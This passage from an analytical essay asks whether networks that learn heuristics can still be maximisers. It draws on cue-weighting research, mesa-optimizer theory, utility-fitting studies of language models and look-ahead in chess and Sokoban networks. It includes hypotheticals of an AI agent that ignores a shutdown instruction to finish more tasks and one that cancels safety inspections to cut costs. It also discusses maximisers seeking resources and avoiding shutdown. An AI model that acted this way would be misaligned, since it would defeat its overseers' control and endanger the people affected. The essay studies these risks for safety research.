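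Under this condition, an agent that added up every cue would make the same choices as one that stopped early. The theorem therefore does not show that stopping early improves choices.

The result also depends heavily on penalising changes in beliefs about reliability. Bogdan acknowledges that it would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead. In a simpler version of the model with yes/no cues, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

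Bogdan tested the theory on seven language models by treating each step of written reasoning as a cue. The models answered 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit. This produced 7,875 responses. For 31 questions, such as forecasts of one-off events, the right answer was "cannot be determined". The other 14 were arithmetic and probability problems with definite answers.

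On the undecidable questions, accuracy fell from 77% with direct answers to 62–67% with reasoning. On the other questions, it fell by less than two percentage points. The estimated drop on undecidable questions was 17 points (95% interval 8 to 26) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between language models.

The effect was strong in three models from the Qwen2.5 family. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed a drop, but it was not conclusive for either model alone. Mistral-7B showed no clear effect, and Phi-3.5 improved with reasoning. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary from question to question, the probability of a harmful effect fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% threshold set in advance.

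These results support the prediction that longer reasoning can do harm, but they are weak evidence that models use fewer cues or would benefit from doing so. A reasoning step is text the model produces, whereas a cue in take-the-best is a new fact about an option. Longer reasoning might also make a model more likely to give a definite answer, which would lower accuracy on questions it should decline to answer but do little harm on questions that have a definite answer. Testing whether ignoring cues helps would require questions with two options, several conflicting cues and a known right answer.

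### What ordinary training favours

The researchers in the Binz and Moskovitz studies deliberately added a complexity penalty. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains what training for accurate prediction favours without such a penalty. In its example, a biologist has measured three specimens of a newly discovered insect species, which are 16, 12 and 15 cm long. Average lengths across species have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best prediction for the next specimen is about 13.8 cm, slightly below the sample average of 14.3 cm.

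A network trained on many such species minimises its average prediction error by reproducing this Bayesian calculation, which uses all three measurements. The network must be large enough to represent the calculation, and no theorem guarantees that training will find the right weights. But training favours using every helpful observation and relying more on the more reliable ones. Limits on complexity can be added but are not required.

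Deep networks are often trained with one such addition, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the simplest training methods, it has the same effect as ridge regression's squared penalty. Another method, the lasso, penalises the absolute values of the weights instead, and it treats overlapping cues differently.

Suppose the same cue appears twice in the input and accurate prediction requires a total weight of 4. Any split of that weight between the two copies gives the same predictions.

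| Weights of the two copies | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 8 | 4 |

The squared penalty is smallest when the copies share the weight evenly, so each of 100 copies would get a weight of 0.04. The absolute-value penalty is the same however positive weights divide the total. With two copies, training in small steps tends to use both even without a penalty, because each step changes their weights by the same amount. If both weights start near zero, both end near 2.

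The penalties also affect weak cues differently. When cues do not overlap and vary equally, a squared penalty divides every weight by the same number. Halving the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. In the earlier example, option B, which leads on the last three cues, still beats option A, now by 3 to 2.

An absolute-value penalty subtracts the same amount from each weight and sets any weight no larger than that amount to zero. Subtracting 1.5 leaves 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Option A now wins by 2.5 to 2, and the three remaining weights are noncompensatory. Here the penalty drops the weakest cue and stops the others from overturning the strongest.

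This seems to conflict with Parpart and colleagues' finding that an absolute-value penalty also leads to tallying as its strength approaches infinity, if the cue directions are known. The results differ because their Bayesian learner treats the penalty as a prior and averages over all plausible weights, and an average of positive values is never zero. Ordinary training settles on a single set of weights, some of which can be exactly zero.

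### Weight penalties in deep networks

The duplicate-cue case applies directly to a single layer. In a deep network, an input affects the answer through a series of weights, which changes the effect of a squared penalty. Suppose a feature contributes through two weights in a row whose product must be 4. The penalty is lowest when both weights are 2, at 2² + 2² = 8. If two separate chains contribute 2 each, the lowest penalty is 4 per chain, which again totals 8. The lowest squared penalty is therefore the same however the contribution is split, as was true of the absolute-value penalty in a single layer.

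A chain of three weights that contributes 4 has a squared penalty of about 7.6, compared with a total of about 9.5 for two such chains that contribute 2 each, so the penalty favours concentrating the whole contribution in one chain. But if one unit reads two copies of an input, the penalty still favours equal weights for the copies. Weight decay can therefore push a deep network towards fewer features while also spreading each feature over many inputs.

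These calculations assume that the chains share no weights and that training continues until the penalty is as low as possible. Features in real networks share many weights, and developers of large language models commonly use training methods in which weight decay is not equivalent to a squared penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages a network to spread the evidence across features, because a network that relies on one feature fails whenever that feature is off.

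Trained networks usually seem to be under little, if any, pressure to use few features, since Gao and colleagues, discussed earlier, had to force most weights to zero to obtain small circuits.

The amount of data also matters, because less-is-more effects are strongest when there are few cases per weight. A large language model trains on trillions of words, so it can estimate the value of common cues precisely and has little accuracy to gain by ignoring them. For rare subjects, its training data may contain only a handful of examples, which is closer to the house-price test with 20 pairs. If scarce data leads networks to learn one-reason rules, several weaker cues should overturn a strong one less often on rare subjects than on common ones. Researchers could check this by training the same network on different amounts of data, with and without weight decay, and testing it on pairs where the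 cues conflict.

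## What the label implies about maximising and satisficing

Many arguments about AI risk concern systems that maximise. A system that always chooses whatever produces the most of some quantity, such as diamonds, has a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it produce more. Learning heuristics would exempt trained networks from these arguments only if the property that makes a policy a heuristic also prevents it from maximising.

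### Learned tendencies and coherent goals

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope come close to this argument in shard theory, an account of how people, and perhaps AI systems, acquire values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form in response to rewards. If someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile is a reward that strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and the person becomes more inclined to seek friendship in similar situations.

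Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that networks trained with rewards do not, in general, pursue reward. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner also considers it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent to settle on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds. Pope makes a similar point about language models in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). Training GPT-4 minimised its prediction error, but Pope doesn't think that minimising this error is GPT-4's goal.

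Neither of them relies on networks using few cues, and Pope's account allows for optimisation. In the interview, Pope divides human values into a tendency to think of certain plans first and an ability to compare plans and select the better ones, and says both have analogies in deep learning. Generating plans and selecting the best is a simple form of search. Shard theory is therefore mainly a claim about what learned systems pursue and in which situations. The short argument from "heuristic" to "not a maximiser" leaves this out.

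AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every effective opportunity to do so. It calls machines that push towards goals without maximising utility "pseudo-agents", and argues that they can exist because exact maximisation is computationally intractable. It is also intractable for chess programs, which cannot calculate the best move in most positions but still beat every human player. Falling short of exact maximisation therefore does not make a system weak or mild.

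### How training can produce search

A network might also learn to search for good actions itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or policies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The paper calls a trained network that runs this kind of internal search a "mesa-optimizer".

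Hubinger and colleagues did not expect most networks of the time to work by search. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured doing most of the work during training and producing "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They argue for search on more varied tasks, where rules prepared in advance have to cover every situation.

They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the task has N kinds of situation that each require a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to supply x bits by its own search costs f(x) of the training bits. The remainder has to be shared among all the situations, so each one receives a total of

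(P − f(x))/N + x

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best value of x for a single kind of situation is 0.5, so nearly all the optimisation comes from training. With ten kinds, the best value is 5, which gives each situation 12.5 bits, compared with 10 bits without any search. If a rule learned for one situation also helps in others, preparing rules in advance takes less training and the advantage of search shrinks.

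A penalty on complexity can favour either simple rules or search. Penalising description length led the networks of Binz and colleagues to one-reason rules when the networks were given the ranking of the cues. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that a list of every turn in a long maze takes more bits to write down than a general method for finding a path. The same penalty could therefore favour a network that searches. A penalty on running time instead favours rules prepared during training.

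None of this depends on the number of cues. Search and heuristics can also work together, as they do in chess programs.

### Finding the best option with few cues

Suppose someone views four flats one after another and cares about a quiet street, a short commute and a balcony, in that order.

| Flat | Quiet street | Short commute | Balcony | Total with weights 4, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
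| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Take-the-best extends from two options to a list. The person keeps the flats with the best value on the first cue, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. Flat 2 drops out because of its noisy street, then flats 1 and 3 because of their long commutes. Flat 4 is the best by this person's priorities, so the person has maximised without checking any of the balconies.

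A satisficer can use the weighted sum instead. With a minimum total of 5, this person rejects flat 1, accepts flat 2 and never sees the other two, which both score higher. The rule is compensatory, because a short commute and a balcony together outweigh a quiet street, but the person does not maximise. The satisficer even looks up fewer cue values than the person using take-the-best, six compared with seven.

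Someone could also satisfice on one cue by accepting the first flat on a quiet street, which is flat 1, or maximise with the weighted sum by calculating all four totals and choosing the highest, which is flat 4. Whether a person maximises does not depend on how many cues they use or whether they trade them off against each other.

Maximising here only means choosing the option the decider ranks first. A language model maximises in this narrow sense whenever it outputs the highest-scoring word, but this doesn't show whether it tries to maximise anything in the world. Arguments about relentless maximisers concern the effects of a system's actions over time, so they require evidence about how the system chooses between those effects.

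### What a utility function requires

Whether cues trade off still matters because it affects whether a utility function can describe a system's choices. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no such function exists for a strict priority order over continuous attributes.

If someone always prefers the flat with the lower rent, and chooses the larger flat only when the rents are equal, no utility function can represent their preferences over a continuous scale of rents. Suppose one could. At each possible rent, a large flat would have a higher utility than a small one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different rents could not overlap, because both flats at a lower rent must rank above both flats at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each rent would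 need a different fraction. This is impossible, because a continuous scale has more possible rents than there are fractions.

This person can still rank any two flats consistently and choose the best from any finite list, so lacking a utility function does not prevent maximising. With finitely many options, numbering them from worst to best gives a utility function. Digital computers store finitely many values, so Debreu's result never strictly rules out a utility function for a digital computer.

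An agent that adds up weighted goals can let many small gains outweigh a more important goal. Suppose an AI agent gives 10 points to obeying a shutdown instruction and 1 point to each task it completes. It will ignore the instruction if this allows it to complete 11 more tasks. If it gave obedience strict priority, no number of tasks would lead it to ignore the instruction. But strict priority can give absurd results when it applies to a continuous quantity. An agent that put the lowest risk of harm first would reject a very useful plan because of a one-in-a-billion increase in risk.

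A utility function also requires consistent trade-offs. The rate at which one good is traded for another can depend on the amounts involved, so that a tenth extra square metre is worth less than the first, but it must not depend on the offer's wording. Suppose an assistant will pay €12 to gain an hour under one wording and accept €8 to give up an hour under another. Someone who alternates between the two wordings can take €4 from it each round.

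### Utility-like preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether utility functions can describe the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the probability of choosing x over y as

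P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

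Mazeika and colleagues also calculated rates of exchange between quantities of different things. They described the utility of N units of a thing X as

U(N) = a ln N + b

where a and b depend on X. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the second, ten lives in the first have the same utility as one life in the second. This was roughly the rate they estimated for GPT-4o between lives in the United States and lives in Japan. A disturbing preference can thus be fully compensatory, since enough lives in one country outweigh lives in the other.

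Mazeika and colleagues estimated these utilities by asking each question with the options in both orders and averaging the answers. If a model always chose the first option, its answers would split evenly between the two options, and the fitted utilities would be equal. Averaging keeps position from distorting the ranking, but it can also make a strong dependence on position look like indifference.

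Other studies show that the way a choice is presented can affect what models choose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how often 30 models favoured long-term over short-term rewards in eight scenarios. Some models' preferences shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others hardly changed. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated models' willingness to pay and found that option order affected even larger models, though less than smaller ones.

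Buchanan and Foster's investment study helps to explain how models can rank options consistently and still have unstable preferences. The models' choices perfectly or almost perfectly satisfied transitivity, which rules out cycles, and continuity, which requires gradual changes in return or risk to have gradual effects. Yet irrelevant features of the menu changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another. These shifts reverse a choice only when the two options are almost equally attractive, so a utility function may predict most easy choices and still mispredict close ones.

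### From ranking outcomes to pursuing them

A utility function can fit a system's behaviour well even if the system doesn't contain that function or act on it. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a "behavioral objective" if it scores 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. A comment on *another argument against maximizer centric alignment* similarly distinguishes the claim that powerful agents roughly fit the description of utility maximisers from the claim that an AI system has an explicit utility function that it maximises from the moment it is turned on.

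Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence that models pursue what they prefer by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences extend beyond choices between two labelled options, but naming a painting only states a preference and requires no effort.

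Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort directly. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven language models, and these utilities predicted 94% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the texts without seeing the promises.

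| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' own preferences had no detectable effect on quality. The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could notice the improvement.

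The models may not have believed in the sponsor. The promises of harmful outcomes count against this explanation, because they were equally fictional and still affected the writing. However, training against harmful requests could produce that reaction without the models weighing outcomes. Most of the ordinary outcomes also involved saving lives, so the models may have had little reason to write worse for the less preferred ones. The experiment shows that a coherent ranking does not automatically motivate better work, but it doesn't rule out that models pursue their preferences in other settings, such as choosing actions over a long task.

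### Look-ahead in game-playing networks

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, showing that a network is an optimiser requires evidence from inside it. There is some such evidence for Leela, a chess network that normally guides a separate search program. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that program. On its own, it takes in a position and rates every legal move in a single forward pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

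In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the network's internal values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in one middle layer for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares without a special role had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

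Jenner and colleagues could also read the player's next move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy. They tested only one line of play in difficult positions, so their results do not show that Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) reports evidence in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela considers several lines, in some cases up to seven moves ahead, and that this depends strongly on the position.

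Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network's developers had not given it an explicit model of the game's future states. For each square, the researchers could read from the network's internal values whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The network dropped some routes that turned out to be impossible. When the researchers altered these plans, the network's actions changed.

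Counting cues would not show whether Leela is looking ahead or relying on a familiar pattern, because it receives the whole board and performs the same number of operations in either case.

But look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Tests like those of Jenner and colleagues showed that the look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. In most cases, the network replaced a forcing move, often one that sacrificed a piece, with a quiet one.

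Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but fails in unusual positions. When they weakened the preference by altering the network's internal values, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The search that generates Leela's training targets gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of the weight, so the preference did not come from a faulty training goal. Leela therefore contains both look-ahead and something like a heuristic, and the heuristic can determine the move even when the look-ahead has found a better one.

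### Naming the property instead

A network that uses few cues may or may not maximise. Knowing that it gives one consideration strict priority is more informative, especially if that consideration is a safety rule, but the network may still maximise whatever it ranks first.

If "heuristic" means that a system satisfices, then the system does not maximise over the available options. Whether this makes it safer depends on its standard for accepting an option and the order in which it considers them. Suppose an agent has to cut a company's costs by 10% and accepts the first plan that does so. If the first such plan is to cancel all safety inspections, the agent will choose it, while an agent that compared every plan on both cost and safety might not.

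The conclusion that Turner, Pope and AI Impacts care about is easiest to defend if "heuristic" means a tendency that is active only in certain situations. A system with such a tendency need not take every opportunity to promote a goal. Showing this requires changing the situation and checking whether the system stops pursuing the goal. The tendency could still be strong and involve planning in the situations that trigger it.

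If the label means that a network does no internal search, Hubinger and colleagues' concern about learned optimisers does not apply to the network alone, but it may still apply to a larger system that contains it. With its usual search program and enough time, Leela finds winning moves that its network alone rejects.
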